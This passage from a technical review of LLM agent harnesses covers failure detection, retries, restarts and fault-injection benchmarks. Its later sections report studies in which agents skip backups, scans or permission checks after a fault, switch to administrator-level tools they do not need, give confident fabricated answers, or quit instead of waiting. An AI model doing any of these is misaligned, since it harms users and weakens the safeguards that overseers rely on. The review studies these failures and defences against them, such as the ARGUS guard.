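By its own count, Sentry resolved 81.7% of 939 detected failures. The rate was 92.6% for invalid actions, 70.2% for unsupported reasoning and 64.0% for lack of progress. On SWE-bench Lite, the rate for lack of progress was only 34.0%. The rate for invalid actions isn't comparable with the others, because an invalid action counts as resolved as soon as the environment accepts the new one. The rates imply that invalid actions made up between 51% and 62% of detected failures, which raises the overall rate.

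Agents often correct their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in records of agents operating computers and websites, and found that the agents had corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The Stanford team copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to give advice and continued each run twice, once with the advice and once without. Neither copy received any later help. According to Sentry's verifier, 33.5% of the agents recovered without advice and 60.5% with it. The final score, which doesn't depend on the verifier, was better with the advice in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and worse in 25. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. This is the strongest evidence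 in the study, but it covers only the advice, not the repair of invalid actions.

Some of the benefit might still come from the interruption itself, regardless of the advice. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested this with a control that retried without advice. A small agent had to gather figures with tools and report a total. Ordinary code recomputed the total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. When a check failed, the harness returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step. Retrying from there fixed 16% of the 55 wrong runs, compared with 45% when the harness also named the failed check.

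Telling the agent the details of the error, including the correct total in 26 cases, rescued 36%, no more than naming the check alone. Overall, task success rose from 52% to 73%, and the repair broke no correct runs because the checks never flagged any. Few tasks allow such an exact check, and Dubey developed this one by studying the same agent's failures. On 120 later tasks, the unchanged checks again flagged none of 64 correct runs.

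Two members of the Stanford team judged 200 excerpts from Sentry's runs, without knowing at first whether Sentry had intervened. They agreed with its decision on whether to intervene in 86.0% of cases, and with its verdict on recovery in 81.8% of the 99 cases that had one. The study doesn't divide the disagreements into missed failures and false alarms, so Sentry's false-alarm rate can't be compared with the break-even rate. The same model acted as agent, detector and verifier, which makes shared blind spots likely.

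Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. It shortened the average SWE-bench Lite task by 32 seconds, probably by ending loops, but added 46 seconds on Mind2Web Replay. The gains were similar with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from 2025. For example, WebShop reward rose from 0.192 to 0.531. Neither model is close to the best models of late 2026, which should make fewer of these errors and correct more of them without help.

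### The harm from needless intervention

Another version of Sentry gave the agent advice at every scheduled check, instead of letting the detector decide whether the agent needed it. The WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 of the agent without any help, and the AppWorld score fell to 23.7%, below the unaided agent's 25.6%. The advice did more harm than these comparisons show, because this version still repaired invalid actions. Repair alone had given a reward of 0.272 on WebShop, so the needless advice cut the reward in half.

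Advice can lower an agent's performance even when it is only included in the prompt. When the Stanford team put all of Sentry's stored lessons in the agent's prompt from the start, and still showed the relevant ones after a failure, WebShop reward fell from 0.364 to 0.296. In one run with lessons from a different system, the agent found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives, as the lessons recommended, and never bought anything.

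More accurate triggers don't necessarily solve the problem. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict whether a run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time, although the test data came from only 21 tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or carried out the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both methods with and without a statistical correction to the critic's probabilities, for four versions in total. The table shows success without the critic, then the range across the four versions.

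| Agent's model | HotPotQA (questions) | GAIA (research tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% → 50–55% | 19% → 9–15% | 6% → 7–9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% → 67–70% | 34% → 23–31% | 15% → 13–16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% → 35–39% | 47% → 12–17% | 16% → 15–17% |

The interventions helped only on the household tasks, which the agents nearly always failed, and only Qwen's gain, at most 2.8 points, was clearly significant. MiniMax lost at least 25 points on each of the other two benchmarks. On the question task, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps. An agent that already had the right answer would take the critic's warning as a sign that it was wrong, start an unnecessary search and trigger the critic again.

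Vasudev and colleagues also tested interventions at random moments, a control that most studies lack. Qwen answered 57% of the questions without intervention, 49% with random interventions at the critic's usual rate, and 51% when the critic chose the moments. Random interventions therefore lowered the score by eight points, and letting the critic choose the moments recovered about two. A simple rule against intervening before step five gave 53%.

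Their explanation uses three rates. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). This is the break-even false-alarm rate from the simple model in another form, with whole tasks in place of steps. In a pilot on household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervention would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. Qwen failed 89%.

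For strong agents, then, a harness should intervene only when an error is unlikely to go away by itself. Duan and colleagues tested whether a model can predict which errors will persist. Their best method, applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 64% of the errors that would persist, and 72% of the errors it picked out did persist. Intervening on the errors it picked out would therefore have been unnecessary 28% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for intervening after every error. Sentry's failure categories, adapted to the same task, did no better than asking a model for a prediction. Duan and colleagues didn't carry out any interventions, so the effect on task success is unknown.

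The number of interventions may matter as well as their timing. *AgentTether* (2026) compared a system that intervened during a run with one that gave guidance only between attempts. On banking tasks, intervening during the run rescued 13 tasks and spoiled three. The rescued tasks had an average of 11.3 interventions, and the spoiled ones had 29.3. Too many interventions may have ruined those three runs, but a run that is going badly also triggers more of them.

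Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention, before using such a system. The overall difference in success rate is a sound guide, but the share of failures that become successes (r) and the share of successes that become failures (d) can each mislead because they include luck. If an agent had an 11% chance of success on every task, rerunning it without intervention would turn 11% of its failures into successes and 89% of its successes into failures. A second run of the unassisted agent on the same tasks would show how much of each rate is luck.

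## What happens when an agent is asked to try again

Before a retry, the harness usually adds the failed action and its error message to the prompt to help the model avoid the mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small language models and found that this record made all of them more likely to write the failed action again.

### How a recorded failure changes the next action

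Most of the tests used a simulated office with twelve tools, for tasks such as finding a contact or writing a file. Gumaan took correct tool calls and introduced common mistakes, such as leaving out a required argument or writing a tool's name in the plural. The test then compared how likely the model was to write exactly that faulty call before and after the prompt recorded the attempt and its error message. The corrective gain is the fall in log-probability:

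G = log P(failed call | prompt before the attempt) − log P(failed call | prompt with the failure recorded)

A positive gain means that the record makes the failed call less likely. The average gain across the six models was −17.4, or about −1.03 for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the call, so the record made each token about 2.8 times as likely on average.

A large relative increase can still leave an action improbable, so Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives: the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four candidates, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose their most likely next token (greedy decoding), they reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate varied widely between models. The smallest, SmolLM2-135M, repeated the call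 in 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did, although the failed call had become more likely for them too.

The record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that said nothing about success or failure. The copying part is the rise in log-probability when the prompt contains the call and the neutral note. The meaning part is the further change when the error message replaces the note. Together they equal −G:

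−G = copying part + meaning part

Copying accounted for about 14.5 of the 17.4, or 83%. The error message added a little more, possibly because it names the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tests, three of the models repaired short Python programs. There, real error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but not by enough to offset the much larger effect of seeing it.

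Rewriting the error message made no measurable difference, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call again in the message made the model more likely to repeat it, as did recording the same failure twice. A harness that passes on error messages quoting the faulty line, as Python's do, may therefore make small models more likely to repeat that line.

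Copying may make every similar call more likely, including the correct one, which gained 4.3 in log-probability on average. But the failed call gained about 13 more than that, so it became more likely relative to the correct call.

### Six ways to ask again

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task and greedy decoding. The six versions of the harness differed only in how they handled a failed call.

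| After a failed call | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 10 of 24 |
| Keep both and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 14 of 24 |
| Describe the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 8% | 8 of 24 |
| Keep both and ban the failed text | 8% | 12% | 10 of 24 |
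| Describe the failure and ban the failed text | 7% | 4% | 8 of 24 |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 67% | 8 of 24 |

The description was based on the harness's error data and might identify a badly formatted argument to a certain tool. In the earlier tests with fixed mistakes, it removed 76% of the rise in the failed call's log-probability. A note with only the fact that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call. When the model chose its own actions, repetition fell by half, but this could be chance because there were only 24 tasks.

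Under the ban, if the model has reproduced a failed call up to its last token, the harness blocks that token. This reduced repetition by more than chance would explain, but it didn't make the model change its approach. In one task, the agent had to save a converted distance to a file and made a formatting mistake. With the ban in place, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, and the call failed four more times.

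Telling the model not to repeat itself had no effect on the failed call's log-probability, and the fall in repetition could have been chance. Yet the agent solved four more tasks with this instruction than with the standard version. Gumaan's interval for the gain excludes zero, but it matches a result of four tasks gained and none lost, for which a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. The instruction may help in some way unrelated to repetition, but a larger test would have to confirm that.

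Deleting the failed step produced the most repetition because it restored the prompt to what it was before the attempt. A model that always picks its most likely token will give the same answer to the same prompt. The 80% repetition rate is close to the maximum, because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat.

The three versions with the least repetition solved no more tasks than the standard one, partly because 18% of this model's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness needed a tool call. For example, the model wrote that it had cancelled a meeting instead of cancelling it. Breaking a loop gives such a model more steps, but the model may waste those too.

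### Do larger models repeat themselves too?

The largest model in Gumaan's study has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that most working agents use. Within each model family, the effect was milder in the larger version. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan doesn't treat it as a prediction.

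Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, recorded how often eight larger models repeat themselves when their environment breaks. The agents had to fix software, and in one test the isolated computer that ran their commands permanently stopped responding. The table covers what each agent did after three connection errors in a row, when it had enough evidence to rule out the brief kind of fault, which clears after two calls.

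| Model | Further calls per run | Exact repeats among them |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.6 | 79.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 | 31.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.5 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.0 | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 9.2 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 8.5 | 0.2% |

Some large models clearly get stuck in loops, but size alone doesn't predict which ones, since the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated itself least. These figures don't measure corrective gain, because an agent may repeat a call on purpose to check whether a service is back, and the test doesn't measure how likely the call was before the failure.

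Haiku's row also shows why a low repeat rate can mislead. Haiku made 74 more calls per run, nearly all of them different, even though none could work. A loop detector that looks for identical calls would have missed most of them.

*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (Qiu, Mower and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between repetition and success in two 8-billion-parameter diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. In 208 situations where an action had just failed, Qiu and colleagues swapped the agent's task for other tasks. This reversed the preference of one diffusion model, LLaDA, between the failed action and an alternative only 6.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for an ordinary model. LLaDA evidently favored the failed action whatever its task.

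The remedy has the model propose up to 20 actions. To choose among them, it hides parts of the task description and measures how well the model can fill them in from the situation and each proposed action. An action that suits the task should make the hidden parts easier to guess, while one that merely appears in the history should not. Compared with taking the first valid action, this reduced repetition in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and randomness setting, and raised average success in 13 of them. In one household test, LLaDA's success rate rose from 8.7% to 16.2%.

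Fewer loops didn't always come with more success, so counting only loops can make a worse version look like an improvement. When the harness instead scored proposals by how well the model could fill in the action's own words, the other model, iLLaDA, repeated itself less in one household test but also completed fewer tasks than it did without any scoring.

### The argument for a clean restart

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the failed attempt before trying again, which is what produced the most repetition in Gumaan's test. The recommendation comes from a mathematical model, the Context-Contaminated Restart Model. An attempt consists of T steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ on later attempts, because the prompt still contains the failed one. The chance that an attempt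 succeeds is therefore p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ the first time and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ after that. The chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

A clean restart returns the chance of success to p₀ on each attempt, so the chance of succeeding at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ. If p₁ is lower than p₀, this is always higher than the chance without restarts. The result is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions that a failed attempt harms later ones and that clearing it removes the harm.

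To test the model, Yang used results for a commercial coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The agent solved 76.1% of them on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt at each problem had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three, so assuming independence overstates success by 17.4 percentage points. Yang's model reproduces the 81.2% if each later attempt has an 11.3% chance of success. With eight steps per attempt, that means the error rate per step rises about sevenfold after a failure. Yang chose p₁ to match the 81.2%, so the close fit is not evidence for the model.

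The original results come from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, which describes up to three consecutive attempts at each problem but doesn't say that failed attempts stayed in the prompt. Differences between problems would explain the figures just as well. If the agent had a 93.7% chance of solving each of 81.2% of the problems and no chance on the rest, independent attempts would solve 76.1% of all problems on the first try and 81.2% within three.

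Yang's other data support this explanation. Two other coding agents started from scratch on every attempt, so earlier failures couldn't have affected them. Assuming that attempts were independent still overstated their success within five attempts, by 37.2 and 34.9 points. Yang attributes these gaps to some tasks being harder than others. The 17.4-point gap is therefore a good reason not to calculate the benefit of retries from the average success rate, but it is only weak evidence that old failures harm new attempts. Gumaan's test is more direct evidence of that harm, at least in very small models.

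### When a restart brings something new

Gumaan's and Yang's conclusions about restarts can both hold because they assume different ways of choosing the next action. Suppose a model gives a faulty call a 60% probability and the correct call 30%. With greedy decoding, every clean retry, which leaves the failure out of the prompt, produces the faulty call again. If the harness instead samples calls according to their probabilities, at least one of three clean retries is correct 66% of the time. If keeping the failure in the prompt lowers the correct call's probability to 10%, that figure falls to 27%. A clean restart then works better, as Yang argues, but only because sampling can produce a different call.

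Qiu and colleagues' results fit this account, since lower randomness brought more repetition in 21 of their 24 comparisons. Gumaan also limits the result about deleted steps to greedy decoding, and concludes more broadly that the prompt should change after a failure in some way other than by including the failed action. Adding a short description of the error meets this condition.

Restarting a whole attempt also discards work, which Yang's model doesn't account for. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, examined this with two recent models on problems from SymPy, a mathematics library. They recombined recorded attempts to estimate what would happen if an agent allowed 30 model calls started again whenever it hadn't finished after 16.

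| Model and problems | One attempt of up to 30 calls | Restart after 16 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, first 7 problems | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, same 7 problems | 68.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all 19 problems | 68.4% | 68.2% |

DeepSeek often needed more than 16 calls, so the restart cut off attempts that would have succeeded. Luna's small gain on the first seven problems came from a single failed attempt and disappeared when Jain and Vedam added twelve more problems.

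Even with an accurate monitor, whether a restart helps also depends on how often a fresh attempt succeeds with the calls that remain. Jain and Vedam's calculation has the same form as the earlier break-even formula, with whole attempts in place of steps. Suppose half of the attempts would succeed if they continued, and the monitor that triggers restarts correctly identifies 90% of those that would succeed and 90% of those that would fail. Restarting then raises the success rate by 35 percentage points if fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, makes no difference if they succeed 10% of the time, and lowers it by five points if they always fail.

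Restarting after an attempt has failed and ended by itself can't make the result worse; it only uses more calls. In Jain and Vedam's tests on four hard problems, 17 of 20 long attempts ended after three invalid replies in a row. Using the leftover calls for a new attempt raised the estimated success rate from 5% to 9%, though this gain is very uncertain because so few attempts succeeded.

A milder restart did no better. After three invalid replies, the harness cleared the conversation but kept the edited files, and gave the model the original problem and a short summary of the changes. Without the restart, 18 of 20 runs ended in invalid replies. The restart stopped runs from ending this way, but none of the 20 runs with it solved its problem, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%. The test is too small to show that the restart did harm, but it does show that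 a harness can remove nearly all fatal formatting errors without the model solving more problems.

Jain and Vedam also gave a fresh agent all the earlier failed solutions to a problem, labelled as failures, and allowed it 12 calls. It solved none of the four problems, although its solutions weren't copies of the earlier ones.

### Choosing between a retry and a backup action

A retry makes sense when something relevant has changed or is likely to change soon, most clearly during a brief outage. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the computer rejected two calls and then recovered. Without a special fallback, the agents still fixed 60.0% of the programs, compared with 60.8% when nothing went wrong, so an automatic-retry rule could add little.

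Such a rule might still help the few agents that give up too early. When agents had a tool for handing the task to a person, they used it during this brief outage in ten of 816 runs and delivered no fix in those runs. Agents don't always need to retry the same tool. In 14 runs of two models, the file editor failed first and the agent kept working. Ten of those agents switched to typing commands, and five of them fixed the program. Three of the four that tried the editor again also succeeded.

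A retry is also reasonable after a formatting mistake if the harness tells the model what to correct, as Sentry does. The model then has new information, and the invalid action has done no damage because it never ran.

Asking again is less likely to help if the state and the prompt have barely changed. CausalPlan uses a backup action for this reason, and Gumaan's measurements support the concern for very small models. A harness can also change how the model works on the problem. For example, ReflexGrad, another agent design, switches to a slower diagnosis after several steps with little progress. For larger models, designers should measure how often a retry succeeds after a failure, because the average success rate includes easy cases that never need a retry.

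Verdent's agent solved 76% of problems on the first attempt, but two more attempts solved only 21% of the problems it had failed. A backup that solved 25% of those failed problems would therefore have solved more of them than both retries combined, even though its success rate would be far below the agent's first-attempt rate.

The harness can also retry first and then switch to a backup. Suppose a retry works 11% of the time after a failure, a backup works 50% of the time, and their failures are independent. Three retries would succeed 30% of the time, while one retry followed by the backup would succeed 56% of the time. Retrying first does no harm if a failed retry takes almost no time and has no side effects. If soup is burning during each attempt, or a retry might send a second payment, the harness should use the backup as soon as it is more likely to work than a retry.

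Sometimes an agent can't succeed by trying again, because it lacks a permission that only a person can grant. Chen and colleagues found that agents facing lasting obstacles of this kind made an average of 39 more calls after they had enough evidence to stop. Giving the agents a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, reduced that average to 17.5. The share of runs that continued until the harness cut them off fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

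## Experiments that make tools fail on purpose

Tools seldom break when researchers need them to, so logs of ordinary use contain little evidence of how well agents recover. Fault injection addresses this by making a chosen tool fail at a chosen point in a test. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Engineers first used fault injection on hardware, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces its use on live online services to Netflix.

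### Separating recovery from ordinary skill

An agent that fails a task with a broken tool might also have failed with a working one, so researchers run the same task with and without the fault and compare the results. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for developers, keeps every tool response the same except one, so that any difference comes from the fault. A test of recovery also needs a second way to reach the goal. In the kitchen game, a researcher could empty the nearest plate rack but leave plates in another rack across the room.

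A fair comparison needs more than one run without the fault, because an agent's results can vary between clean runs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel, and checked whether six models still reached the same final state as in a clean run. Two clean runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% agreement after a timeout was only slightly lower. Of the four kinds of fault, only a message that a tool no longer existed clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

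### A disabled function and a second route

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, built a test in which an agent always needs a backup plan that is available to it. The test contains 830 questions about databases and 4,450 small functions for answering them. Every question has at least two solutions. For example, to list the employees who report to Shelley, the agent can call one function that takes the manager's first name, or it can look up Shelley's employee number with a second function and pass the number to a third.

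The functions have meaningless names, so the agent has to search their descriptions. When it first calls a function that would lead to the answer, the harness replaces that function with one that always returns an error. The error message states that the function is unavailable and that the agent should try a different one.

| Model | Success without faults | Success with the fault | Share of success kept |
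|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 55% |

The last column shows fault robustness, the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues found to be close to 1 for most of the models they tested. The two studies used different faults, and in this study retrying can't help because the function stays unavailable.

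In more than half of Gemini's and GPT-4o's failures, the agent's searches never found the function it needed. In another quarter, the function appeared in the results but the agent never used it. Mistakes in combining functions or in calling the right one were less common. These figures include ordinary failures as well as failures to recover, since Gemini would have failed about half as many questions even without a deliberate fault. The failure counts for the three open models don't match their success rates, so the breakdowns for those models may contain an error.

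A second experiment shows more directly where recovery went wrong. Wang and colleagues removed the search and put the necessary functions in the prompt. With only three functions to choose from, Qwen's success rate dropped little when one stopped working. After they added 81 irrelevant functions, its success rate with the fault fell below 40%. Qwen could evidently work around the failure when it had few functions to choose from, but often couldn't pick the right ones out of a long list. A harness might therefore help by naming a few likely substitutes after a failure, which requires far fewer resources than a complete backup planner.

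Some of these models also had trouble recognising a hopeless task. When only irrelevant functions were available, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, but Qwen generally kept trying until it ran out of turns.

### Tests on models from 2026

All five models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *When Tools Fail*, with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each simulated fault produces either an error message or a plausible but wrong value, and it either affects one call or lasts for the rest of the run. A quarter of the tasks can be completed in only one way. If a fault blocks that way for the rest of the run, the right response is to stop, and the test counts stopping as a success.

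| Model | No fault | Error, one call | Error, permanent | Wrong value, one call | Wrong value, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Same, with a warning | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Same, with a warning | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

The warning is a longer prompt that tells the agent tools may fail and describes ways to recover. With it, Claude did almost as well when errors were brief as when there were none. Permanent errors remained hard for both models, even though the agent only had to find another route or stop. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in runs with faults, so it is unknown whether it hurts performance in ordinary runs, where it might make an agent distrust good results.

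Larger models weren't much better at recovering. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size came with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary success but only 5 in recovery. Six models is a small sample, but *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports a similar result. When tools failed, the larger of two open models did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one.

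The newest models do better, at least on simple tasks. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while requests failed or responses went missing. The prompt supplied the text for both, so the tasks required little planning. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every observed case that could be completed, with or without recovery advice. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, improved from 72 to 82 correct results in 96 runs when the harness gave it advice and information about what had actually happened.

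An earlier version of the advice made GPT-4o mini less successful. The model succeeded in 124 of 216 runs with the advice, compared with 142 with a neutral reminder to take another turn. In all 20 cases where the advice turned a success into a failure, the server had sent a request to slow down for one or five seconds. The agent only needed to wait, but it stopped and reported that it couldn't finish. This may be because the advice included an instruction to report incomplete work if a step remained blocked. In a separate experiment with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, there were 17 cases where the model failed with the advice but succeeded with the reminder, and none where the reverse happened.

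### How a faulty response changes the next action

A wrong value is harder to recover from than an error message because the agent first has to notice it. In Kraishan's experiment, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they detected the wrong value.

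*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared what agents told the user after different faults. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the computer denied access to a file, 15% of runs ended that way, and in 78% the agent admitted that it had no result, which is better for the user than a wrong answer.

They added a monitor that used ordinary code to check whether the values in an answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. A stronger model also gave the agent advice after errors. Together, these changes raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version of the monitor, which instead asked a model whether the answer was invented, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

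Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, looked at a single decision more closely. They used customer-service tasks from a shop, in which the agent can call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer. They replayed the correct actions up to a point where the agent looks up an order, and replaced the response in one of three ways:

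- an error message;
- the order with a false status, such as one that changes whether the shop's policy allows a cancellation;
- the order with a payment method that doesn't belong to the customer.

They then computed the probability that the model, Qwen3-8B, gave to each of the 17 possible actions at that moment and at later steps. The error message changed the most likely action in 28 cases, and in 16 of these the new choice was to look up the data again, which is a sensible retry. The false status changed the most likely action in 15 cases. Nine of the new choices were actions that write to the shop's database, and none were to look up the data again. The false payment method had almost no effect.

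Xu and colleagues also tested a possible trigger that compares how surprising a response is with and without the conversation so far. It reacted to 45 of the 53 error messages, and to the false payment method in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct one had appeared earlier. But the false payment method hardly mattered, and the trigger did not reliably react to the false status, the one change that pushed the agent toward writing data. A simpler precaution is to look up the order again just before any action that changes it, even if nothing seems wrong.

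The experiment tests only how one small model chooses its next action on one kind of task. The database still contained the true status, so it might have rejected some of the writes.

### Recovery that loses a safeguard

Sometimes the agent knows that a step has failed and finishes the task by another route that leaves out a protection. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and twelve kinds of task. Each task required a protective step: keeping a copy of a file before changing it, scanning a file and confirming permission before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. The researchers judged the runs by what happened to the files and data, and ignored the agents' own reports.

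The protective step failed temporarily in one group of runs, while faults were random in another. Among runs that ended normally, agents lost the protection after a fault in 41 of 249 runs with a faulty protective step and in 9 of 247 with random faults. Part of this gap arises because agents in the two groups encountered faults at different rates. In 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection, the agent still completed the task. For example, an agent might upload the report after the scan had failed, and the user would receive the expected result with no reason to suspect a problem.

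Even when every tool worked, agents skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%). Faults in protective steps raised the overall rate of unprotected runs to 49.4%. The models differed widely. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it usually ignored the protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs with a faulty protective step.

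Better information about the failure didn't solve the problem. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues gave some agents digitally signed evidence of whether the protective step had succeeded. In 68 runs, the agent verified that the step had failed but still planned the unprotected action.

Agents may also respond to a failure by using a more powerful tool than the task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, such as administrator access. Any of the six could do the job, but the ordinary ones sometimes failed temporarily. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 of 544 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, for a total of under 10%. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%.

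Labelling each tool with its level of access cut unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026). On most models, though, the label alone mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the agent had tried the ordinary ones.

### Keeping requirements apart from the plan

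Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, takes the decision about protections away from the agent. The agent can change its plan freely, but the harness stores the requirements separately, so a new plan can't remove them. For an action *a* in state *s*, let O(a, s) be the set of requirements that apply. The unmet requirements are

U(a, s) = { o in O(a, s) : no evidence for o is valid in s }

and the harness executes the action only if this set is empty.

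The evidence has to concern the particular file, destination and user. If the scan fails after the user gives permission, that permission remains valid and only the scan is missing. If the agent edits the file after a successful scan, the scan no longer counts because it covered different contents. Calling the scanner isn't evidence, since the call may have failed.

When the agent proposes a new sequence of steps, ARGUS can first try it on a copy of the files. Copying a file before changing it passes this test, but changing it first fails, even though it also leaves a backup, because that backup doesn't contain the original version. Even after a sequence passes, ARGUS checks the requirements again just before each sensitive effect, such as an upload, and applies the same check to every tool that could produce that effect.

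Ma and colleagues compared three set-ups in 864 runs with four models: no guard, a guard that only blocked unprotected actions, and a guard that also told the agent what was missing and how to supply it. There were 97 losses of protection in the 288 unguarded runs and none in the 576 guarded runs. A guard that has correct rules and covers every route should prevent every loss, so this result mainly shows that the software worked as designed. It doesn't show that a company could list every requirement and route in a real system.

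The effect on completed tasks was harder to predict. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with assistance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with blocking alone and all 35 with assistance. In matched comparisons, assistance raised DeepSeek Flash's completion rate by 22.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 36.1). The estimate for GPT-4o mini was larger (30.6 points), but its interval reached zero. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little to gain because it already completed nearly every task with blocking alone.

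Most of this benefit probably came from the explanation of what was missing. All three set-ups had the same recovery tools, and agents carried out only 21 plans that ARGUS had tested in advance. A designer could therefore start with a gate and a clear message, and add tests of whole plans later.

The last check also has to cover permissions, which can change while the agent is recovering. In a scripted test, the user's authority expired, changed or could no longer be confirmed between the plan and the action. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier permission allowed all 112 actions. A version that rechecked permission just before each action rejected all 112 and still allowed recovery when the permission was valid.

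### The same conditions for every fallback

A fallback must meet the same conditions as the action it replaces, but it needn't repeat the same steps. If the usual scanner is down, another approved scanner gives equivalent protection, but an upload tool that skips the scan does not, even if it delivers the file reliably.

This applies to every kind of fallback. Repeating a failed scan keeps the requirement in place, whereas switching tools may drop it unintentionally. A backup rule can also omit a requirement. CausalPlan's table, for instance, has no test for forbidden actions. The simplest safeguard is to put the fallback's action through the same check as the model's own proposals, as Chowdhury and Li's power-grid system does.

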